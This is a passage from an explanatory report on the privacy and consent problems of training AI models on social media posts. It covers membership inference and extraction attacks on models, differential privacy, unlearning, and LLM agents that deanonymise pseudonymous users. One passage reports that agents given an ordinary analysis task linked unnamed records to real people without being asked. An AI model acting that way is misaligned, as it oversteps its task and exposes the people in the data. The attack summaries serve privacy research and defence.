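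Individual consent and community approval cannot replace each other. Suppose 2,000 autistic volunteers gave informed consent for a project to train a model on their tweets. The model could still pick out autistic people who had refused to take part. Letting the community reject the project would give those people some protection. But a group of advocates who supported the project could not consent on a stranger's behalf to the use of that person's tweets.

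Asking a community for consent is hard to do well. Autistic people on Twitter, for example, have no elected body to speak for them, and the few who come to a design session may be unusually keen on technology or unusually hostile to it. Researchers should probably treat a community's objection as a strong reason to stop and its approval as advice. Even together, individual and community consent don't cover people who are monitored but whose posts were not used for training, such as applicants to a university that runs the finished model on their accounts.

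Jaiswal and colleagues add that ethics board approval does not necessarily make a study ethical. Ghosh and colleagues had committee approval for their LiveJournal study, which relied on "implicit consent". Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, report a consensus among American-style review boards that public, pseudonymous posts without identifying details do not need human-subjects review. A researcher can therefore follow every rule without anyone asking whether the people who wrote the posts would agree. A board may also do little about how an insurer later uses the model, since its job is to protect the people being studied.

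### A million posts from Bluesky

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, uploaded a million posts from the social network Bluesky for use in machine learning research. The posts came from Bluesky's "firehose", a public stream of all activity on the network, and each included its time and its author's identifier. Hundreds of people replied angrily, and the next day van Strien removed the dataset and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent", according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*.

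People rarely find out about a dataset of their posts while it is new and clearly refuse, but these Bluesky users did. The person who uploaded the dataset respected their refusal, while others took it as a provocation and made bigger ones. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes new collections of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts. The person who made the largest told objectors that they should not have posted.

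Bluesky said it would like to let users tell outside developers whether they consent. Gülen (2024) notes in *Your Bluesky posts might be training AI* that developers would be free to ignore the signal. It would still be useful, because a scraper who ignored a recorded refusal could no longer claim that nobody had objected.

### Whether asking is practicable

Critics of a consent requirement argue that there are too many people to ask. Jaiswal and colleagues, who favour explicit consent, concede that obtaining it for each study can be impractical. Many accounts are dormant, and people who reply to researchers probably differ from people who don't, so a model trained only on volunteers may work badly for everyone else.

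The argument that asking everyone for consent is impractical is hard to answer for general pre-training collections, which contain billions of posts, but it is weaker for datasets that teach a model to recognise an illness. Yates and colleagues had 9,210 users with a self-reported diagnosis, and a team could send that many messages. More people might agree than researchers fear. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 53% said they would let a university researcher use one of their tweets if asked, though the request was hypothetical and covered only one tweet. A message that begins "we noticed you once mentioned a depression diagnosis" could also alarm people. Data donation, in which people volunteer their own data, avoids this problem.

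If researchers can't ask for consent, they don't have it, and they need some other justification. Rowe and colleagues take this position. They used a language model to sort through 5.7 million Reddit posts for complaints about AI, and wrote that public availability "does not equate to implicit user consent". They did not ask the people who wrote the posts either, and relied instead on precautions such as releasing summaries in place of the posts and paraphrasing every example. Readers can judge whether those precautions were enough, which is harder when researchers claim consent that nobody gave.

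The second argument is that people cannot judge what they are agreeing to. Solove, a law professor, applies this argument to nearly all consent in privacy law. The purpose of data analysis is to find things that aren't obvious, so people cannot know what their data will reveal. Thousands of organisations hold data on each person, and reading their privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year, according to one study Solove cites. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove still can't confidently decide whether to share personal information on Facebook. Stricter consent rules may make things worse, because a company with a record of everyone clicking to agree feels entitled to do more with the data.

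Solove concludes that the law should treat most consent as "murky", a weak licence that comes with duties. Organisations would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, stay within people's reasonable expectations, put people's interests before their own, and avoid unreasonable risks. Under this approach, Solove argues, a line in the privacy notice is not enough for AI training that people would not reasonably expect, even if they clicked "accept". A company that sold the police a model trained on its users' support-forum posts would probably breach the duties to stay within users' expectations and put their interests first, whatever its terms said.

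Elvy, who is also a law professor, thinks Solove gives up on consent too early. Courts already ask whether an online notice was conspicuous and whether the user clearly agreed, and privacy law could borrow those tests. Elvy also objects to allowing weaker consent where the risk is low, partly because it is unclear where low risk ends. That line is hard to draw for social media posts, because a remark about sleeping badly looks harmless until someone puts it in a depression dataset.

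Solove's argument about unknown uses is also weaker when researchers ask for consent to a narrow use. Patients agree to operations without understanding everything that could go wrong, and their consent still counts, partly because the surgeon can do only what they agreed to. A research team could similarly promise to use the posts only to train one model and to give that model only to two clinics. If the team publishes the dataset, it loses control of the posts and can no longer keep that promise.

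Solove's idea of murky consent does little to justify scraping, because it concerns organisations that at least post a notice or ask for a click. Most people whose posts end up in a scraped dataset received neither from whoever copied their posts.

### Withdrawing after training

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can withdraw it, and training makes withdrawal difficult. Before training starts, the team can delete the person's posts from the dataset, but common privacy precautions can make those posts hard to find. Mankarious and colleagues, for example, replaced usernames with random integers. A team that did this without keeping a key would have to search for an author's posts by their wording.

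Deleting posts after a model has been trained on them doesn't change the model. The Hamburg authority says that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data, so an objection to Meta affects only future training. This is why the dispute over Meta's deadline mattered. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, complained that Meta had set a cut-off of 27 May 2025 although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Users could still object after that date, but by then Meta might already have used their old posts.

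Developers can also delete the model or retrain it without the person's posts. Jaiswal and colleagues deleted theirs. Retraining a small classifier is cheap, but retraining a large general model every time someone withdraws consent costs far too much, and methods for removing particular texts from a trained model are still imperfect.

If monitored people withdraw consent, the operator can stop reading their posts and delete their scores without changing the model. This makes withdrawal technically easier for them than for people whose posts were used to train it.

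A consent request for training should say how long people can withdraw and what withdrawing will do. For instance, it could say that people can have their posts completely removed until 1 March, and that after that date the team will leave their posts out of later versions but keep using the existing model.

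## What a trained model keeps of the posts it learned from

A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts its training text well, and every post in the dataset slightly affects the result. The file contains no list of posts that a developer could open and edit, but for some posts, a stranger can recover the wording from the model or at least work out that the post was in the training set.

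### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model memorises a training text when it stores the text closely enough that someone could reproduce or detect it. Memorisation is hard to measure because a model can also predict a text well by having learned the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separated the two by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text using that model. They compared the bits needed with the trained model and with a reference model that had learned from much more data. If the trained model needed fewer, they treated the difference as what it holds about that particular text. For example, any model of English can predict most of the phrase "wide awake at four every morning" in a post. If the post also named a small clinic, and the trained model predicted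 the name far better than the reference model did, that would be memorisation.

Extraction means getting a model to write out its training text. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage (a token is a word or part of one) and checks whether it continues with the next 50. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) credits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with showing in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could repeat training text word for word. Google has since run the 50-token test on about a million training passages for its Gemma models. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), every Gemma model with ordinary training had memorised some of the passages, though newer models had memorised fewer.

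Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training set. Models usually predict their training text slightly better than similar unseen text, so the tester checks how well the model predicts the text. The tester may also compare the result with reference models' results, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Researchers report how well the test works as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, or as the share of training texts it catches while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of the others.

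A text can be easy to detect as training data but practically impossible to extract from the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 documents that their membership test most confidently identified as training data for one model. Of these, 713 were in the training set. Extracting even the easiest of them with a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 prompts.

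In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and argue that researchers give memorisation far too much attention compared with threats such as inferring people's traits from what they write. They are probably right about extraction of most public posts. Anyone can read an open Reddit post on Reddit, so recovering it from a model matters mainly if the author has since deleted it. Revealing that someone's posts were in the training data can be more sensitive, because outsiders can't look that up if the researchers kept their dataset private.

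### How much fits in a model

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Random strings have no grammar to learn, so a model can do well only by storing them. The models stored more as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Estimates vary with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work.

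By any of these estimates, a large model has very little room for an ordinary post. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that learned from 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. If the model shared its capacity evenly, a 25-token post would get about a twentieth of a bit, while storing it in full takes roughly 100 bits.

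Membership tests on single texts do badly against models with very large training sets. Hayes and colleagues ran the strongest evaluation of this kind, training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. When they trained each model as usual, with one pass over a dataset suited to its size, the AUC never reached 0.7 (0.5 is chance), and for the largest model it was 0.55. Their method compares the target with 128 reference models, which an outsider could hardly afford to train for a commercial model. Tests that need less computation often do no better than chance. Hayes and colleagues' models were much smaller than today's leading ones, but Morris and colleagues predict that tests on the average text get harder as the training data grow relative to the model.

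*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that a low average score can hide leakage concentrated in a few records, and some posts are much more exposed than others.

Repetition is the best-understood cause of memorisation. Each time a text appears in training, the parameters shift towards it again. Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset ten times, and the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth. Social media is full of repeated text, such as jokes, copied warnings and personal sign-offs. Removing repeated texts before training, called deduplication, greatly reduces extraction. When Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate and used a large enough dataset, their models reproduced training text no more often than text that was not in the training data.

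Rarity also raises the risk. A model can predict a typical complaint about insomnia from thousands of similar ones, but it can learn an odd phrase, a rare illness or an unusual combination of facts only from the post that contains it. The model is therefore more likely to retain details from the posts of people with the most recognisable stories.

The size of the training set matters most for monitoring models, because developers usually make them by fine-tuning on a small dataset, often going over it several times. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 passages from news articles, once by adjusting all the parameters and once with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. Their test for whether a passage was in the training data needs only the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and a copy of the original model.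 The table gives the share of training passages the test caught while wrongly flagging 1% of other passages.

| Model | Parameters | All parameters adjusted | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA gave a lot of protection against memorization, but less in larger models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter's parameters can store at least 2 bits each, so a large adapter trained on a small dataset still has the capacity to store many posts.

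### When the training set is a list of patients

If researchers built a training set by collecting posts from people who said they had depression, learning that someone is in it reveals a diagnosis, whereas learning that a news article was in a training set harms nobody. Datasets like the one by Mankarious and colleagues also label people's posts on other subjects, so someone who knew only a user's remarks about football could in principle test whether those remarks carried the depression label.

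Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, fine-tuned two Llama models with LoRA to tell posts on r/depression from posts on other health forums, then tested ways to identify which posts had been used in training. The simplest test, which looks at how confident the classifier is about a post, did little better than guessing. Comparing the classifier with a second one, trained on different posts from the same collection, gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65. When they applied that comparison only to posts that were hard for a third classifier to label, the AUC rose to 0.87.

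Any decent classifier is confident about an easy post, so its confidence doesn't show whether the post was in the training data. If a classifier is confident and correct about an ambiguous post, it was probably trained on that post. The 0.87 therefore applies only to the most exposed posts. The post about new tablets and waking at four, which doesn't name an illness, might well be one of them.

The same method worked on classifiers that look for distress in conversations. It identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distressed, with a false alarm rate of 5%, which was 3.5 times as many as existing methods. The test used published research data, including crowdsourced support chats and therapy transcripts, and did not involve a leak from a real service.

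In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) ran a simple test on two film-review sentiment classifiers and got much weaker results, with AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.58. This should not reassure developers much, since a simple test also found almost nothing in Hughes and colleagues' depression classifiers.

A tester may be able to detect that a person's posts were used in training without having those posts. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on about a million comments by 5,194 Reddit users, and on news articles and emails. They then tried to detect whether a person's writing had been used, using only other texts by the same person. The attack was nearly perfect in some cases. It worked best on people who had contributed a large share of the data,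 wrote unlike everyone else, or repeated a characteristic phrase. The paper's example of the danger is a model fine-tuned only on writing by people with a rare disease. An employer with some of an applicant's emails could use such a model to check whether the applicant was one of them.

A positive result is most dangerous for people the tester already suspects, because how much it reveals depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose a depression model leaked as badly as the smallest model in the table, so that the test catches 82.6% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one Reddit user in 10,000 is in the depression group, a user who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of being in it, so nearly all the positives from testing strangers would be false. But an employer who already thought a user had a 50% chance of being in the group would be about 99% sure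 after a positive result.

Hughes and colleagues also tested simple defences. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's scores lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than a point. More noise lowered the attack's AUC on one model from 0.87 to 0.70. The noise protects a model only if outsiders have to query it through a service, because anyone with a copy of the model can leave the noise out. It also works less well if people can submit the same post many times and average the results.

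Developers who have few examples of illness often copy those examples to bring the two groups closer in size. Using each text twice raised the AUC on ambiguous texts by 0.11 on average, and using it four times raised it by 0.14. Paraphrases that Hughes and colleagues generated with a language model lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 and still made the classifier more accurate than one trained without extra examples, so developers have little reason to keep using exact copies.

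### Testing positive because of someone else's post

Membership inference is risky evidence that a company trained on an author's posts, as *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers took 200 news articles that existed in several slightly different versions and fine-tuned models on some versions but not others. They set a standard test to wrongly flag 1% of articles that weren't in the training data. When the training data contained a near-copy of such an article, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time.

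Deduplication did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed articles that were at least 80% similar by a standard measure and retrained the model, but the versions that survived still set off the test in more than 90% of cases. Articles with the same meaning but different wording caused false alarms far less often, about 10% of the time when the test allowed for 5%.

Viral posts circulate in many slightly different copies, so a test that identifies one as training data may show only that the model was trained on some version of it. This weakens the evidence for an author who wants to complain that their post was used. It could also hurt people who were never in the dataset. Someone who posts a well-known quotation about despair could be wrongly identified as a depressed user because a patient in the dataset posted it too.

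### Differential privacy

Defences like noisy scores and deduplication stop the attacks that people have tried so far. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

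M is the randomized training procedure. D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, such as a post. S is any set of models that training might produce. The condition must hold with the datasets in either order, so adding the post can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives better protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails.

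When ε = 1 and δ = 0, any model is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to result from training with the post as from training without it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance (odds of 1 to 1) that the post was in the dataset. However they study the model, they can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. An attacker who started at 1% could reach at most about 2.7%. With ε = 2, an even chance could rise to 88%. With ε = 8, it could rise to 99.97%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

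To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much any one record can change the parameters at each step, then add random noise to the combined change. The noise hides whether a particular record was in the training data, but it also hides some of what the model should learn. The loss of accuracy was small on one standard test of language understanding, where Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, reached 87.8% with ε = 6.7, against 90.2% without protection.

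Differential privacy protects the people whose posts are in the training set but not the people the model monitors, because the model can still learn what depressed people tend to write without revealing who any of them are.

### One author, many posts

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one record. If a record is a post, a person with many posts gets much less protection than a person with one. Under the basic rule that Chua and colleagues set out, a guarantee of ε per record becomes kε for someone with k records. At ε = 0.1 per post, the snoop's even chance can rise only to about 52% for an author of one post. For an author of 500 posts, ε becomes 50, so the snoop's odds could rise by a factor of e^50, about 5 followed by 21 zeros, enough to make the snoop virtually certain. The allowance δ also grows, and any realistic starting value soon exceeds 1, at which point the formula guarantees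 nothing.

If each text is protected at ε = 0.1, users in the Mankarious depression group, with 236 texts each, would have an ε of almost 24 in the worst case. Chua and colleagues use tighter accounting, which gives better figures for the usual training method, and real attacks normally fall well short of the limit. However, Kandpal and colleagues found that protection per record only partly stopped them from detecting people who had contributed many texts, as most people in mental health datasets have.

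Author-level differential privacy treats everything a person wrote as one record, so D and D′ differ by all of one author's posts. Developers can keep at most, say, ten posts per author and add enough noise to hide the combined effect of all ten. Alternatively, they can pick a group of authors at each training step, average the effect of each author's posts, cap that average, and add noise. Chua and colleagues found that the second method usually gave better models.

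Differential privacy can make a model much less accurate. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, whose senders ranged from one email each to 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. It was 18.6 without protection, 28.3 with author-level ε = 8, and 33.4 with ε = 1. On a set of book summaries, where the protected unit was a book, perplexity rose much less, from about 24 to 27. Classifying depression would be easier than writing text, so a classifier might lose less accuracy, but when there are few diagnosed users, each one's contribution is harder to hide.

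Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start rather than only at fine-tuning. It learned from 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text, with ε of at most 2. Google could not detect any memorisation on the 50-token extraction test. But the model answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 of the same size. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as unprotected models from about five years earlier.

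The privacy guarantee in *VaultGemma* applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each author. One sequence can contain several short documents, and a prolific Reddit user's comments could be spread over hundreds of sequences. The mixing of sources allows the same document to appear in the data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. To guarantee privacy for each author, a developer would have to know who wrote each document. Web collections often do not record authorship, and replacing usernames with random numbers preserves it only if each author keeps the same number throughout.

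### Taking posts out of a finished model

A developer who has agreed to delete someone's posts from a model has three main options, which differ in what the developer can prove afterwards.

Retraining means deleting the posts from the dataset and training again from the start. The new model cannot have learned anything from the deleted posts, and the developer can prove this with records of what went into the training run. The main obstacle for large general models is cost. One way to reduce it is to split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that deleting a post means retraining only one of them, though the combined result is usually less accurate. Retraining does not recall copies of the old model that other people have downloaded, or remove reposts from the dataset. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an author who tests the new model could still get a positive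 result because somebody else's copy of the post stayed in the dataset.

Approximate unlearning trains the existing model a little more so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while its other abilities stay roughly the same. The result should resemble a model retrained without that text, but for a large language model the developer can usually show only that particular tests no longer find the text. On a large pre-trained model, a membership test would probably have found nothing before the unlearning either, so a negative result afterwards is nearly worthless as evidence that the unlearning worked. A negative result on a fine-tuned classifier is better evidence, provided the developer uses a strong test and includes ambiguous posts.

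Output filters compare a model's text with a list of forbidden text and block any match, without changing the model. A filter can guarantee that those exact strings will not reach users of the service, but a paraphrase may get past, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The operator also has to keep some record of the posts it promised to delete, even if only a coded fingerprint of each. Filters are useless for most monitoring models, which are classifiers that output scores rather than text.

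Operators of large models often give people no way to remove their posts from a trained model. Mireshghallah and Li report that EU authorities made X delete data it had processed unlawfully between May and August 2024, but that posts already used to train Grok cannot be taken out of the model. A university team with a depression classifier could remove posts much more easily. It could keep a private key linking posts to accounts, collect withdrawal requests, and retrain every few months without those people's posts, which would take little work compared with building the dataset.

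## What a model can work out about the author of a post

Deleting someone's posts from a training set, or training with differential privacy, limits what a model keeps of those posts. Neither step stops a model from reading the person's next post and inferring things they did not write. Memorisation can expose only text that was in the training data, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization*, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it is given. The risk therefore extends to monitored people whose posts were never in a training set.

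Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 worked out that the writer came from Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre. The invented post about new tablets and waking at four contains similar clues. The writer started a medicine about three weeks ago, sleeps badly, and says "tablets" where an American would more likely say "pills". A few more remarks, about a bus route or a local school, might be enough for a model to guess the town.

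### Guessing traits from ordinary remarks

Attribute inference means working out a trait that an author did not state, such as age, income or place of birth. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight traits, using 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They could see which forum each comment came from and search online. They then gave the comments, without the forum names, to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%), with 86% accuracy for location. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

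The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and counted only traits that they felt fairly sure of themselves, about two of the eight per profile, so GPT-4 wouldn't necessarily discover 85.5% of the facts about any Reddit user. They also had no way to check their labels with the users. The experiment does show that a model can do the work of a careful human reader at a tiny fraction of the cost, which matters a good deal where the work of reading posts was the obstacle to profiling people.

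Later work used labels that came from the users. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used the Reddit histories of 208 people who had given their age and sex in the tags beside their usernames, and removed comments that stated these facts outright. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 92% of the answers right just by reading each person's history. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because random guessing would get about half the sexes right and an age range counted as correct if it included the true age.

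Khan and colleagues also built a tool that traces each guess to the comments that led to it. These typically made up about 3% of a person's history, or roughly a dozen comments for someone with the dataset's average of 450. When the model saw only those comments, it got the trait right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it saw the same number of comments chosen at random. An author who knew which comments mattered could therefore hide a good deal by editing about a dozen of them.

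Most people probably don't know what a model can work out about them from their posts. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. This weakens any claim that people who post in public have accepted what others can learn from their posts.

Profiling doesn't need a powerful model either. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) tested simple classifiers trained on Reddit comments by people whose gender, country or personality type was known. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, though results varied by forum and trait. An operator who already runs a monitoring model could probably add guesses like these at little expense.

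### Putting a name to an account

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account. A single trait fits millions of people, but a town, a profession and an unusual hobby together may fit only one. Pseudonyms used to give decent protection, a form of practical obscurity, because someone had to search by hand.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the answers and avoid exposing people who were really anonymous. They used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a description of each person drawn from their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly,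 named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

The agent gave 251 answers, of which 226 were right, so its precision was 90%. It was looking for 338 people and found 226 of them, so its recall was 67%. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is very confident, but then it finds fewer people. A stalker might be happy with a list of three possible names, but a police force that acts on every name should want very high precision.

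In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, a search picked out the most similar accounts, and stronger models compared these and gave a confidence score. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right. At this precision, the new method found 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method, adapted from a study that identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%. Searching without the comparison step found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the models' reasoning about candidates.

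The method did much worse on Reddit's film communities. The researchers split the comments of each of 9,781 users into two artificial accounts, one for the main film forum and one for smaller film forums, and tried to match the halves. At 99% precision they matched only 2.8%. The method could use only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more. The low overall figure therefore reflects how little these users had revealed more than how safe Reddit is.

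Another test split each Reddit user's general comments into an earlier and a later set, with a one-year gap between them. The method matched the two sets for about a third of users at 99% precision. People who abandon an account and open a new one to leave something behind face a similar risk of having the two accounts linked.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding. Recall would therefore be lower for ordinary accounts. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same, so precision would fall too. If the agent had found 50 of the 338 people and still misnamed 25, only two-thirds of its answers would have been right. Someone using the method could respond by accepting only matches with higher confidence. The researchers calculated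 that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method could still identify about 9% of the people with a match at 90% precision.

The researchers also ran one test on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists after removing identifying details, and an AI agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

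Some newer models can recognise a writer without searching. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports tests in which a model received one text and was asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Those reviews had never been public, so the model was not simply recalling them.

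Memory still plays a part, because the model's accuracy depended on how much of a person's other writing was in its pre-training data. Extraction tests don't measure this risk. Even if nobody can get a model to repeat someone's old posts, having learned from them may help it recognise what that person writes next on another site under another name. Someone with ten years of Reddit comments might open a throwaway account to describe an abusive parent and be recognisable from that post alone. The 69% is probably too high for this case, since it comes from people's regular accounts and many people write differently when they are trying to hide.

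### Datasets without usernames

Researchers who share social media datasets often replace usernames with numbers, but the text can still be used to identify the authors. These datasets are therefore pseudonymous, though researchers often describe them as anonymous.

The easiest way to identify the author of a post is with a search engine. Anyone with the dataset can search for an unusual sentence and may find the original post, with the username and a link to the rest of the account. A quotation in a published article carries the same risk and also reveals what the researchers thought the sentence showed. An article that printed "still wide awake at four every morning" as an example of depressive language would attach that description to whoever wrote the words. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases every excerpt it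 prints to prevent this. Paraphrasing helps against a search for the exact words, but it protects the writer less if the new version keeps their town, job and date of surgery.

Automatically removing personal details from posts gives the people who wrote them only limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that masked names, places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with no place names. On the traits that human readers had found hardest to infer, its accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. GPT-4 could still use dialect and context after the tool removed a name such as "Melbourne".

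Mental health datasets increase the risk of identification because they usually keep each person's posts together, and the film experiment showed how much easier people are to identify when they have written more. Anyone who identified a person in the depression group would also learn that the person had mentioned a diagnosis.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify people from the search histories that AOL released without names in 2006. They discarded histories in which people had searched for themselves, then picked 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. The agent proposed names, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them against public evidence. That one-in-four rate can't be applied to the whole dataset, because they chose the most promising histories. Still, the searches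 were two decades old, and some of the people had probably searched for things about their health or marriages that they had never told anyone.

Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues also invented test cases in which an agent received records without names, other information about named people, and an ordinary analysis task. An agent running Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A researcher who gives an agent a pseudonymised dataset for routine analysis might therefore get names back. Telling the agents to protect privacy could suppress this, but they then did their tasks less well.

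Identifying someone may cost only a few dollars, which makes it hard to argue that such datasets fall outside the GDPR. In the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen advises platforms to detect scraping and restrict bulk exports. Lermen is less hopeful that AI companies can block such uses, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking, and nobody can supervise models that people run on their own computers. These measures don't help people whose posts are in datasets that others have already downloaded.

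### How well models detect mental illness

Age and location are fairly easy to infer because people often mention things related to both. Mental illness is harder to infer, although many monitoring models are built to detect it.

*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) avoided the doubtful labels that most such studies use. Its 1,006 participants consented to the use of their tweets and completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. Software counted the kinds of words each person had used in the past year on Twitter, such as pronouns and negative emotion words, and a statistical model learned to predict depression scores from the counts.

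The model explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores among people it had not been trained on. A model that used age and gender instead of words did slightly better. The text model also predicted social anxiety as well as it predicted depression, and generalised anxiety rather better, so a high score could point to any of several conditions.

Kelley and colleagues then tested why other studies report much better results. They trained a model to predict whether the same people's tweets contained words related to depression. It was 83.6% accurate, compared with 57% for a similar model trained on the questionnaire results. Only half of the people who used the words reached the questionnaire's cut-off for clinical depression. The more accurate model had learned to detect who talks about depression, which is different from detecting depression and much easier.

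These models only counted words. A modern language model that reads whole sentences would probably do better, but it would still learn to reproduce its labels. Aladağ and colleagues took more care over labels than most, and had two psychiatrists label 966 posts from the Reddit forum r/Narcissism. Their best classifiers used numerical representations of text from OpenAI's language models and had an average F1 score of about 0.90. They were nearly perfect when the comparison posts came from forums on other subjects, where the topic alone does much to distinguish the posts. In a test on only 74 posts, all from r/Narcissism, the best classifier caught 89% of those whose authors showed narcissistic traits and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

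The psychiatrists judged posts and never met the people who wrote them, so the score measures how well the classifier imitates a psychiatrist reading Reddit, not how well it diagnoses people. The #ActuallyAutistic classifiers had a similar problem because their labels came from a hashtag.

### When the condition is rare

Operators usually run these classifiers on populations where few people have the condition. Suppose a monitoring model scans 100,000 accounts and 2% of the owners have the condition. The model has 80% sensitivity (also called recall), so it flags 80% of the owners who have the condition. Its specificity is also 80%, so it leaves 80% of those without the condition unflagged.

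| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Does not have it | 19,600 | 78,400 | 98,000 |
| Total | 21,200 | 78,800 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 21,200 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct. If half of the accounts belonged to people with the condition, about 80% of the same model's flags would be correct, which is why results from balanced tests look so much better.

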